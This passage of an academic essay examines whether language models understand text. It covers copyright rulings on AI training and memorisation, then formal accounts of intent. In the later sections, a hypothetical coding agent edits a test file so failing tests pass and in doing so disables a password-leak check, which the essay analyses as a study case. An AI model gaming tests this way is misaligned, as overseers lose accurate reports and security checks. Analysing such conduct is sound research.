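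Other defenders of training make the opposite claim, that machines learn much as people do. In *Fair Learning* (2021), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that courts should treat learning as a lawful purpose under the first fair use factor. They said that people and machines often copy expression only to learn the ideas in it. A company that trains a self-driving car on photographs of stop signs wants the car to recognise stop signs and doesn't care how artistic the photographs are. Lemley and Casey were more doubtful about systems trained to imitate expression, such as one that writes songs in the style of Ariana Grande. They would also extend the principle to people, so someone might be free to copy a scientific article for the facts in it.

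A related argument compares training to reading. The law gives authors rights over copying, distribution and public performance, but not over reading, so someone who reads a pirated novel does not infringe by reading it. If training is how a machine reads, perhaps the copies it requires should also be allowed. Brauneis replies that the law does not restrict reading partly because people remember so little of what they read. If everyone could recall each page perfectly after seeing it once, showing someone a book would be much the same as giving them a copy, and Congress would probably have written different rules. The U.S. Copyright Office also rejected the analogy with human learning, because training uses perfect copies and leads to models that create at "superhuman speed and scale".

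Defenders who rely on this analogy have reason to welcome evidence of understanding, since it makes the machine look more like a reader. But even an exact analogy would not be enough to establish fair use. The Office pointed out that a student can't copy every book in a library and call it fair use because she wants to learn from them, and has to buy or borrow them instead.

*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) shows that this applies to serious research too. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles to read later. They presumably understood the articles in every sense, and they wanted them for the facts and ideas they contained, which nobody owns. The Second Circuit ruled against Texaco, finding that a scientist's copies served the same basic purpose as buying the journal, "to have it available on his shelf for ready reference", and that publishers had established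 a workable market for photocopying licences.

Sag uses *Texaco* to distinguish his theory from fair learning. The scientists read the photocopies, which therefore communicated the authors' expression to people, so the use was expressive. The court's second reason, that a licensing market existed, is harder for his theory because publishers can now say that a market in training licences exists too. Sag answers that in *HathiTrust* the same court counted lost licence fees only where the use substitutes for the original. If a judge accepts that answer, *Texaco* does not undermine his argument about audience. The case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that copying becomes fair because the reader understands and learns.

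The lack of understanding doesn't make copying fair either. A printer who, like the man in Searle's room, doesn't understand Chinese still infringes copyright if he prints and sells a Chinese novel without permission. Turnitin's software probably understood the students' essays no better, yet its copying was fair. Unlike Turnitin, the printer is selling the work to people who want to read it.

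## What courts have decided about training, and whether understanding mattered

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models within two days of each other in June 2025. Both found that the training was fair use, but they disagreed about whether training a model on books is like teaching a pupil with them.

### Learning to write from other people's books

Judge William Alsup ruled first, on 23 June, in the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Three authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and bought millions of print copies, which it scanned and threw away. It kept the files in a permanent central library and used sets of books from that library to train the models behind its chatbot, Claude.

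The plaintiffs argued that training a model on their books was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but rejected their conclusion. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get hold of a book, but nobody expects them to pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He compared Anthropic's models to an aspiring writer who wants to produce something different from what she has read. The plaintiffs also feared a flood of competing books, and he answered that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* reports that he called the purpose of the training "quintessentially transformative".

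Alsup did not find that Claude understands books, though his comparison with a reader may sound like such a finding. He was willing to assume that Anthropic's models had learned from the books' creative elements and had kept compressed copies of the text. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, largely because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic ran software between the model and the public to filter out such text, and Alsup said that the authors would have had a different case if users had seen it. His reasoning is therefore close to Sag's audience argument. Proof that Claude understood nothing it had processed would make the comparison with a reader less persuasive, but there would still be no infringing output.

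According to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), Alsup held that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use but building a library from pirated ones was not, and he sent the piracy claims to trial. A model would learn the same things from a pirated file as from a scan of the same book, so its understanding can't explain why Anthropic won on one and lost on the other. The parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works. The settlement also makes it unlikely that an appeal court will ever review Alsup's ruling on training.

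On 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, decided a similar claim by thirteen authors against Meta. The company had trained its Llama models on books from "shadow libraries", online collections of copyrighted works that anyone can download for free. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) describes how Meta also trained the models further to keep them from reproducing their training text. Even prompts designed to make Llama reproduce the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words of any of them.

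Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but thought the comparison with schoolchildren was badly wrong. A teacher who uses a novel in class, he reasoned, does not create a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. His objection was about the market, so it would apply whether or not the machine understood the books.

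He also distinguished training from the way a person reads. He explained that a model predicts a missing word, updates its "general understanding of language" based on whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. No part of the ruling depends on his use of the word "understanding".

Meta argued that it had used the books only for the statistical relationships between their words, not for their creative expression. Chhabria rejected this extraction argument because those relationships result from how authors chose and ordered their words, and those choices are how people express ideas. He therefore found that the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, favoured the authors. But this factor rarely decides a case, and he still considered the training transformative. A court can therefore reject the claim that a model takes only statistics and still rule for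 the developer.

Chhabria's main concern was what he called market dilution. A model might produce so many romance novels or biographies that people bought fewer by human authors, even if none of the new books copied an old one. He thought this would often defeat a fair use defence, but the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of it (quoted in Sookman, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, 2025). They had relied mostly on two other harms, that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that they had lost licence fees for training. He called both arguments "clear losers" (Law360, *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*). Meta won, he wrote, only because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" (quoted in Skadden, *Fair Use and AI Training*, 2025). The ruling left open a separate claim about how Meta had obtained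 the pirated files.

Functional understanding could affect a case about dilution, but in the opposite direction to what the comprehension argument suggests. A model that can keep a plot consistent over 300 pages competes more seriously with novelists than one that can't. But a court would look for that effect in sales figures and would have no reason to ask how the model keeps track of the plot.

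### A search tool that never showed what it had copied

ROSS Intelligence lost its case even though users of its product never saw the text it had copied. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search court opinions. The opinions are free to copy, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which summarize each point of law and link to the relevant passage. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-English questions with passages from about ten million opinions. The system did not generate text.

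The program had to learn which passages answered which questions:

1. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions.
2. The drafters based questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, because this was "an easy way" to frame them.
3. They labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great one was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
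4. ROSS converted the memos into a machine-readable form and trained the program to recognise which kinds of passage went with which kinds of question.

An expert for ROSS found that the questions based on 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the wording of the headnotes and differed from the wording of the opinions. The trial court compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes.

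The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first thought that fair use might depend on what the program had learned. In 2023 he left it to a jury to decide whether the program had only studied patterns of language to find quotations from opinions, which would favour ROSS, or had learned to reproduce the editors' creative drafting. Evidence from inside the program might then have decided the case, but by showing whether it had taken expression, not whether it understood any law. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, changed his mind and ruled against ROSS without a trial. ROSS argued that it had turned the headnotes into "numerical data" that no user saw. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* reports that he rejected this argument because ROSS had used the data to build a competitor to Westlaw.

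*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges at the June 2026 appeal hearing spent much of their time on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. The court's opinion describes training as learning to recognise patterns in pairs of inputs and outputs. The court decided the first fair use factor by looking at what the finished product was for, so it didn't need to ask whether this learning amounted to understanding.

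According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that using headnotes in training, where nobody reads them, was "arguably" a slightly different purpose from showing them to lawyers. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had made this conclusion easier to reach by conceding at the hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*).

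ROSS also relied on cases such as *Sega*, in which programmers had to copy protected code to reach the unprotected parts. The Third Circuit answered that ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions and had used the headnotes because doing so was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", the court wrote. ROSS pointed out that it had taken a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. It also found that ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

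This is the hardest American ruling to reconcile with the audience argument. ROSS communicated none of the headnotes' expression to its users, as Sag's theory requires, but still lost. A defender of the theory can say the case is unusual because the tool competed directly with the source of its training text. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "a decidedly niche application" after Bibas's ruling. That may limit how far the decision reaches, but it doesn't explain why competition should matter if copyright protects only the communication of expression, and the Third Circuit evidently thought copyright protects more than that.

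ROSS would have lost whether or not the court found that its search engine understood law. The court held it against ROSS that the tool was a replacement for Westlaw. Understanding legal questions would have made the tool a better replacement, and its purpose would have been the same if it understood nothing.

In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, the nonprofit that has defended training as fair use, objects that the court got "merger" wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea. Headnotes are an obvious candidate for merger because Westlaw tells its editors to state one point of law accurately, generally in the court's own language and if possible in under 800 characters. The court found the editors' choices creative enough for copyright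 protection, but left open whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word would qualify.

On fair use, Authors Alliance (2025) had argued in a brief to the court that the first factor should favour any use with a distinct purpose, even if the two companies' broader business aims were similar. On that view, ROSS copied to train a program, and the later competition should be considered under market harm. The disagreement is about how broadly to describe a purpose. Both products fit the description "helping people find the law", but only ROSS's fits "teaching a program to match questions with passages". The Third Circuit's broad description has some support in the Supreme Court's Warhol decision, but a broad enough description would make almost any two competitors' purposes the same.

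ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

### Remembering a text and understanding it

The American rulings concern copying before and during training. Courts in Munich and London have considered whether the finished model is itself a copy, which depends on how much of its training text the model has memorised.

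In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation by dividing books into passages of 100 tokens, giving a model the first 50 tokens of each and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the 50 individual tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny unless each of those is close to 100 per cent. If each were 90 per cent, the probability of the whole continuation would be only about 0.5 per cent. For it to reach 50 per cent, the average per token has to be about 98.6 per cent.

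Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that level for passages covering about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. The figure was 0.13 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. The same model can therefore contain much of one book and almost nothing of another, probably because popular books are copied and quoted far more online.

Memorising a text does not require understanding it. A singer can learn an aria by ear and perform it perfectly in a language she doesn't speak, and a compressed file can preserve every word of a novel. A model might store a song as a sequence in which each token makes the next almost certain, without any internal state that tracks what the song is about.

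Understanding does not require memorisation either. A model can often tell what the writer of a letter is annoyed about, even if the letter was written that morning and so was never in its training data. General knowledge can even make stored examples unnecessary. Once the small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock had a method for producing sums, it no longer needed a list of them.

A model may also recite a sonnet and explain its metaphors. A publisher could therefore extract a chapter from a model that its developer has shown to represent concepts, and neither finding would establish that the model only stores text or that it holds no copies.

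### Whether a model contains a copy

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". When users asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, it gave them mostly correctly, without searching the web. OpenAI argued that its models' weights reflected what they had learned from the whole dataset and did not store particular training texts, and that users were responsible for any lyrics their prompts produced.

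The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on its copyright claims against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. The lyrics were too long and distinctive for the chatbot to have matched them by coincidence, so the court concluded that the models had memorised them and that the weights therefore contained reproductions. European law covers copies made by any means and in any form, and the court accepted that this includes a copy that exists only as values governing the probability of each token. The court also held that the chatbot's answers were further copies, and that OpenAI was responsible for them because simple requests had been enough to produce them.

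OpenAI also relied on Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them for information such as patterns and trends. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes when preparing a dataset. But it held that memorising a song is not part of the analysis, because the analysis doesn't need the complete lyrics to remain in the model. Sag similarly accepts that training is not a non-expressive use of works that a model memorises. The Munich court went further than Sag, because it found infringement in the weights as well as in the answers that people read.

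Even if OpenAI had proved that its models understood the songs, it would still have had to explain why they could output the lyrics. The judgment could still be appealed when the court issued it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generated pictures. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

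Justice Joanna Smith held that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but that this model was not one because it had never stored any of Getty's photographs. Getty had not tried to prove otherwise. It argued instead that a model is an infringing copy if developers had to copy photographs to make it, even if the model retains none of them. The judge disagreed, but in December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

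Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes produced pictures with a distorted Getty watermark. The model had learned to draw the watermark because it appeared on a great many training images. This is consistent with the finding that the model stored no photographs, since models most reliably retain what their training data repeats.

The Munich and London decisions conflict less than their results suggest. In Munich, the model's answers were strong evidence that it had retained nine particular texts, whereas in London neither side argued that the model had retained any particular photograph. A British court following Smith's reasoning could still find that a model that had memorised a book was an infringing copy, because it would store the work. Neither court needed to know whether the system understood a lyric or recognised what was in a photograph.

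### The case against OpenAI in New York

The largest test of these arguments is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, before Judge Sidney Stein. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and the other news plaintiffs include the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, and the court had not ruled by 2 November 2026.

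OpenAI's supporters rely on the idea that training is a form of analysis. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the court that developers do not copy works for anyone to consume or distribute. This is the audience argument, and it would be equally strong if the models understood every article. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government also sides with OpenAI, and that it thinks training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability.

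The publishers reply that training and the original articles share a purpose, which is to deliver news to readers. They also say that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise, meaning to handle texts unlike those they were trained on. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises both arguments. Both closely follow the ROSS decision, though it does not bind Stein because his court is in a different circuit. In ROSS, the Third Circuit also considered the purpose of the finished product and whether the copying was necessary. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, cites ROSS in its own brief and argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

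The publishers' point about generalising comes closest to making a model's abilities relevant. If a model could learn to summarise and reason equally well from other texts, OpenAI would find it harder to justify copying news. An experiment could test this by training one model with news articles and another without them, then comparing the two on the same tasks. It would measure how much the articles contribute to functional understanding, and a small contribution would help the publishers' case. It would not show whether either model understood the text in any sense beyond the functional one.

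Memorisation is also in dispute. OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in a sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the figure is right, it is good evidence that ordinary users seldom receive the publishers' text from the model. It is much weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because a model can contain an article that hardly anyone asks for. The rate in ordinary use would matter under Alsup's reasoning, but a court that followed the Munich court would also ask what someone could deliberately extract.

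The publishers also complain about retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page while answering a question and uses its text in the reply. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers ChatGPT's training probably fair but the reproduction of fetched pages probably not. If Stein agrees, OpenAI could win on training and lose on retrieval, even though the same model processes the text in both.

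## What a system must understand before it can intend something

The courts could rule on training without deciding whether a model understands books. But anyone who claims that a model intended to mislead its user has to address whether the model understands what it is doing, because intending a result requires some understanding of it. How much the model must understand depends on what distinguishes an intended result from one that an agent only foresaw, risked or caused by mistake.

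### Intention, foresight, recklessness and mistake

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, cannot get a program to pass its tests. It edits the test file so that the tests pass, instead of repairing the program. The same edit turns off a check that a programmer added to catch leaked passwords. The file's history shows what the agent did, but not what part the loss of the check played in its choice.

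The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines several states of mind that could fit this story. A person acts purposely if their "conscious object" is to cause the result, as when the agent edits the file to get rid of the check. A person acts knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain, even if they are aiming for something else. Someone who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk acts recklessly. The agent would be reckless if it put the chance of breaking the check at one in five and edited the file anyway without good reason. Someone who should have been aware of such a risk, but wasn't, acts negligently. If the agent mistakenly believed that the check was in another file, whether it was negligent depends on how carefully it should have looked.

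An agent may be at fault for a harm it did not aim to cause. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths are not his aim, but he knows they will follow. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in the UK it can be enough for murder. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton argues that algorithms are more likely to cause criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a single outcome and lack common sense.

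Many people think that intended harm is worse than foreseen harm, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who hits a military target, knowing that the attack will kill as many civilians. But our judgements about intent are unreliable, because we are more likely to call a result intentional if we disapprove of it. Someone might say that a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower intended the worker's death, but that a man who does the same to save five people only foresaw it. A colleague who is angry about the missing check may make the same error about the coding agent, which is one reason to want a definition of intent that does not depend on how bad the result was.

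The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Bratman (1987) concentrated on intentions for the future, treating them as parts of incomplete plans that organise what we do over time. A coding agent that means to restore the check tomorrow has this kind of intention, if it has any. The formal definitions below concern the intention with which an agent acts.

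### A test with payoffs

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from a rough counterfactual test. An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To apply the test, we need to know how the agent thinks the world works, how likely it considers each outcome, and how much it values each one (the outcome's utility).

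In the coding example, suppose the agent gains 10 units of utility if the tests pass, loses 2 if the check is off, and loses 1 for the effort of editing. If it leaves the file alone, the tests fail, the check stays on, and its utility is 0.

| What would happen anyway | Utility of editing | Utility of leaving the file alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 0 |
| The tests pass | 7 | 10 |
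| The check goes off | 7 | −2 |
| Both | 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

An agent that maximises its utility edits the file. It intends to make the tests pass, because it would leave the file alone if they were going to pass anyway. Turning off the check is an unwelcome side effect, since the agent would still edit the file if the check were going to be turned off anyway.

The full definition needs some notation. Let *a* be the action the agent chose and *a′* an alternative. *V(a)* is the expected utility of *a*: the utility of each result the agent considers possible, multiplied by the probability the agent gives it, and added up. *O* is the set of outcomes we are asking about, and *O′* is a set that contains *O* and perhaps others. *V(a′ | O′ ← a)* is the expected utility of the alternative if everything in *O′* turned out as it would have done under *a*. *REF(a)*, the reference set, contains the alternatives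 with which we compare *a*. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if some *O′* meets two conditions:

1. *V(a) ≤ V(a′ | O′ ← a)* for at least one *a′* in *REF(a)*. Once the outcomes in *O′* are secure, some alternative is at least as good.
2. No smaller set taken from *O′* meets the first condition.

In the example, *a* is editing the file and *a′* is leaving it alone. If *O′* contains only the test result, it meets the first condition because 7 is less than 10, and the second because, with nothing secured, 7 is more than 0. The set containing both the test result and the check also meets the first condition, since 7 is less than 8, but it fails the second because the test result is enough by itself. The second condition therefore excludes side effects.

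This shows that the agent intended to affect the test result, but not which result it intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result must be the best for the agent of those it considered possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons for an act and would still act if any one of them were removed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a bomber who values the deaths of two people equally and would plant the bomb for either. Similarly, suppose a coding agent gains 5 units if the tests pass and another 5 if the check is off, and still loses 1 by editing, so that editing is worth 9. If either result were going to happen anyway, leaving the file alone would be worth only 5, so the agent would still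 edit. It would stop only if both were going to happen anyway, when leaving the file alone would be worth 10. Applying the rough test to one outcome at a time would suggest that the agent intended neither result, but under the full definition it intended both. So if an agent would still edit when the check was going to be off anyway, we can conclude that turning off the check was a side effect only after ruling out a combined reason of this kind.

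The result also depends on what the agent believes causes what. In a variant with the original payoffs, the check makes the tests fail. If the check were going to be turned off anyway, the tests would pass without an edit, and leaving the file alone would be worth 8. In this case, the agent intends to turn off the check as a means of getting the tests to pass, although it would prefer to keep the check.

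The choice of reference set also matters. Suppose the agent could also repair the program, which would take 6 units of effort and so be worth 4. If we compare editing only with repairing, the tests pass either way, so the saving in effort explains the choice, and passing no longer does. If repairing took as little effort as editing, it would also be worth 9. Both explanations are correct, because passing the tests explains why the agent edited the file instead of giving up, while saving effort explains why it edited the file instead of repairing the program. An investigator has to say which of these questions a claim about intent answers.

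### Intending an outcome only in some circumstances

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the last part of that definition. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets utility when the user keeps watching. The outcome with the most utility is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program can't influence. Because that is the best possible outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, and doesn't intend the watching that its own recommendations produce.

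Ward and colleagues instead ask which outcomes the agent intended in which circumstances. They call a complete specification of the chance factors outside the agent's control a setting, written *e*. A policy, *π*, is a rule that picks an action for whatever the agent observes, and *π̂* is an alternative policy from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

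1. *O* belongs to a set of variables *Y*, each with its own collection of settings, and *e* is in the collection for every variable in *O*. *W* stands for all these collections together.
2. *E<sub>π</sub>[ΣU] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[ΣU<sub>Y<sub>π</sub>|W</sub>]*. Here *ΣU* is the agent's total utility, and *E* is its expected value under the policy in the subscript. The notation *Y<sub>π</sub>|W* means that we hold the variables in *Y* at the values they would have had under *π*, but only in the settings in *W*.
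3. No smaller choice of variables or settings meets the second condition.

Suppose that the coding agent's tests are unreliable and would pass half the time even with the old file. The agent must choose whether to edit the file before it knows whether this is one of those runs. Under the original payoffs, editing is still worth 7, and leaving the file alone is now worth 5. If we guarantee a pass only in the runs that would otherwise fail, leaving the file alone is worth 10. Guaranteeing a pass in the other runs changes nothing. The agent therefore intentionally causes the pass only in the runs that would have failed.

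Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This condition excludes lucky results that the agent could not influence. It also handles a well-known case in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not represent the two as the same person.

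Both definitions depend on which outcomes we count as separate. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a trolley away from five people onto a side track that loops back toward them. The trolley hits a man on the side track, which stops it before it reaches the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, the person intended the death. Similarly, although line 40 was the check, someone could say that the coding agent intended only to delete the line and merely foresaw the loss of the check.

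Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the common worry that what looks like an intended harm may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely tied to a foreseen harm. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention should not treat outcomes as interchangeable just because the agent knows they always occur together. A logic that did so would make the opposite error, counting some foreseen side effects as intended.

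We might hope to look inside a machine and see which outcomes it represents separately, but Williams and colleagues caution that the methods for dividing a model's activity into features produce more or fewer of them depending on the researchers' choices, and that there may be no single correct division. Causal intervention can still help. Researchers could try to change the state for "the check is off" without changing the one for "line 40 is gone", and see which of them affects the decision. If they could never separate the two, they would have no basis for saying that the agent intended only to delete a line.

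### What the agent has to represent

To intend an outcome, an agent has to represent the outcome, such as a test passing, and represent its action, such as a code edit, as leading to it. It also has to act because of both representations, so that it would act differently if it represented the test as certain to pass anyway or the edit as useless. The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives a similar definition, quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), in which the agent wants the outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

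An agent can have functional understanding without meeting these requirements. For example, it might edit test files expertly because training made that its habit whenever tests fail. The requirements describe a narrow kind of representational understanding. An agent can intend to make a test pass without understanding what the program is for, just as a child can intend to ring a doorbell without knowing how it works.

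An intention about a particular thing in the world also seems to require some referential understanding. To intend to turn off a colleague's password check, an agent needs a state that is about that check and not just about the words "password check". An agent that reads the file containing the check, edits it and sees the results has a more direct link to the check than a model that only discusses files in conversation.

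Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that models' words refer, think any intention required must be very slight, no more than a general one to belong to a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that speakers often need specific intentions to settle ambiguities, though these may be implicit and speakers may be unable to put them into words.

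If implicit intentions are enough, evidence from inside a model is relevant. A model writing about a fishing trip may have an internal state that selects the river sense of "bank" and controls what it writes next. Having such a state falls short of intending a reader to take the word in that sense, but evidence of this kind could count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

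Both formal definitions take the agent's beliefs as given. To apply them to a language model, someone first has to show that an internal state functions as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for this, and a state can meet each of them to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that what researchers read from the model's state should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs should help to explain why it succeeds. But this standard is weak by itself, because other properties can coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a sentence. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed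 that the probes had not been detecting belief.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup and disbelieve the negation. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should not be confident of both. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as one that tracked truth.

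Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, from cities to medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for a practical reason: we can't use a method that works only on familiar subjects to learn what a model believes about new ones. They report weak evidence against it. In one study, the direction in a model's activity that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated sentences.

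Use means that the model's output depends on the state in the way appropriate to a belief. Suppose that someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is hard to establish because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with more accurate beliefs, but would use them differently.

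In the coding example, researchers would look for an internal state that represents the belief that the edit will turn off the check. The state should accurately represent which edits turn off which checks, reverse when the edit leaves the check alone, and work the same way for other files and other kinds of check. Testing whether the agent uses the belief is harder, because a foreseen side effect need not influence the choice. With the original payoffs, the agent would edit the file whether or not it believed the edit would turn off the check. Researchers who changed the belief and measured only whether the agent made the edit would see no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had made a mistake. They would also need to measure something the belief should affect, such as whether the agent warns its colleague.

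Meeting all four standards would establish that a system has a belief, but not that it has an aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what drives an animal, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We have no such list for language models, so we often know neither their beliefs nor their goals. The same paper suggests studying models that take actions as well as produce text, because a coding agent's actions can contradict what it says.

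### Intent as a matter of internal representation

The most direct way to support claims about intent is to require that a system have the representations the formal definitions describe. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a related approach. They judge whether a model has beliefs, desires and intentions by its internal representations and its dispositions to act.

On this basis, researchers may say that the coding agent intended to silence the check if they show that it internally represents the check being off, that it represents the edit as producing that result, and that changing either representation changes its choice. They may not infer intent from the edit, a successful probe, or the agent's statement of intent alone. Attributing intent in this way does not require a position on whether the agent is conscious.

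Intention is harder to attribute when the link between action and outcome exists only in the weights. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* considers agents that learn by trial and error without building a model of the world. If an action led to reward in training, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. One could say that such an agent wants the reward and has learned that the action tends to produce it. But when it acts, it may not represent what will follow.

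The rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a milder example. The model represented "rabbit" in advance, and this influenced the words leading up to it. It is unclear whether the model also represented those words as a way of reaching "rabbit", because training may only have connected one set of features to the other. It seems fair to say that the model planned the rhyme, but it intended the rhyme only if a learned connection can count as a belief that those words would lead to "rabbit".

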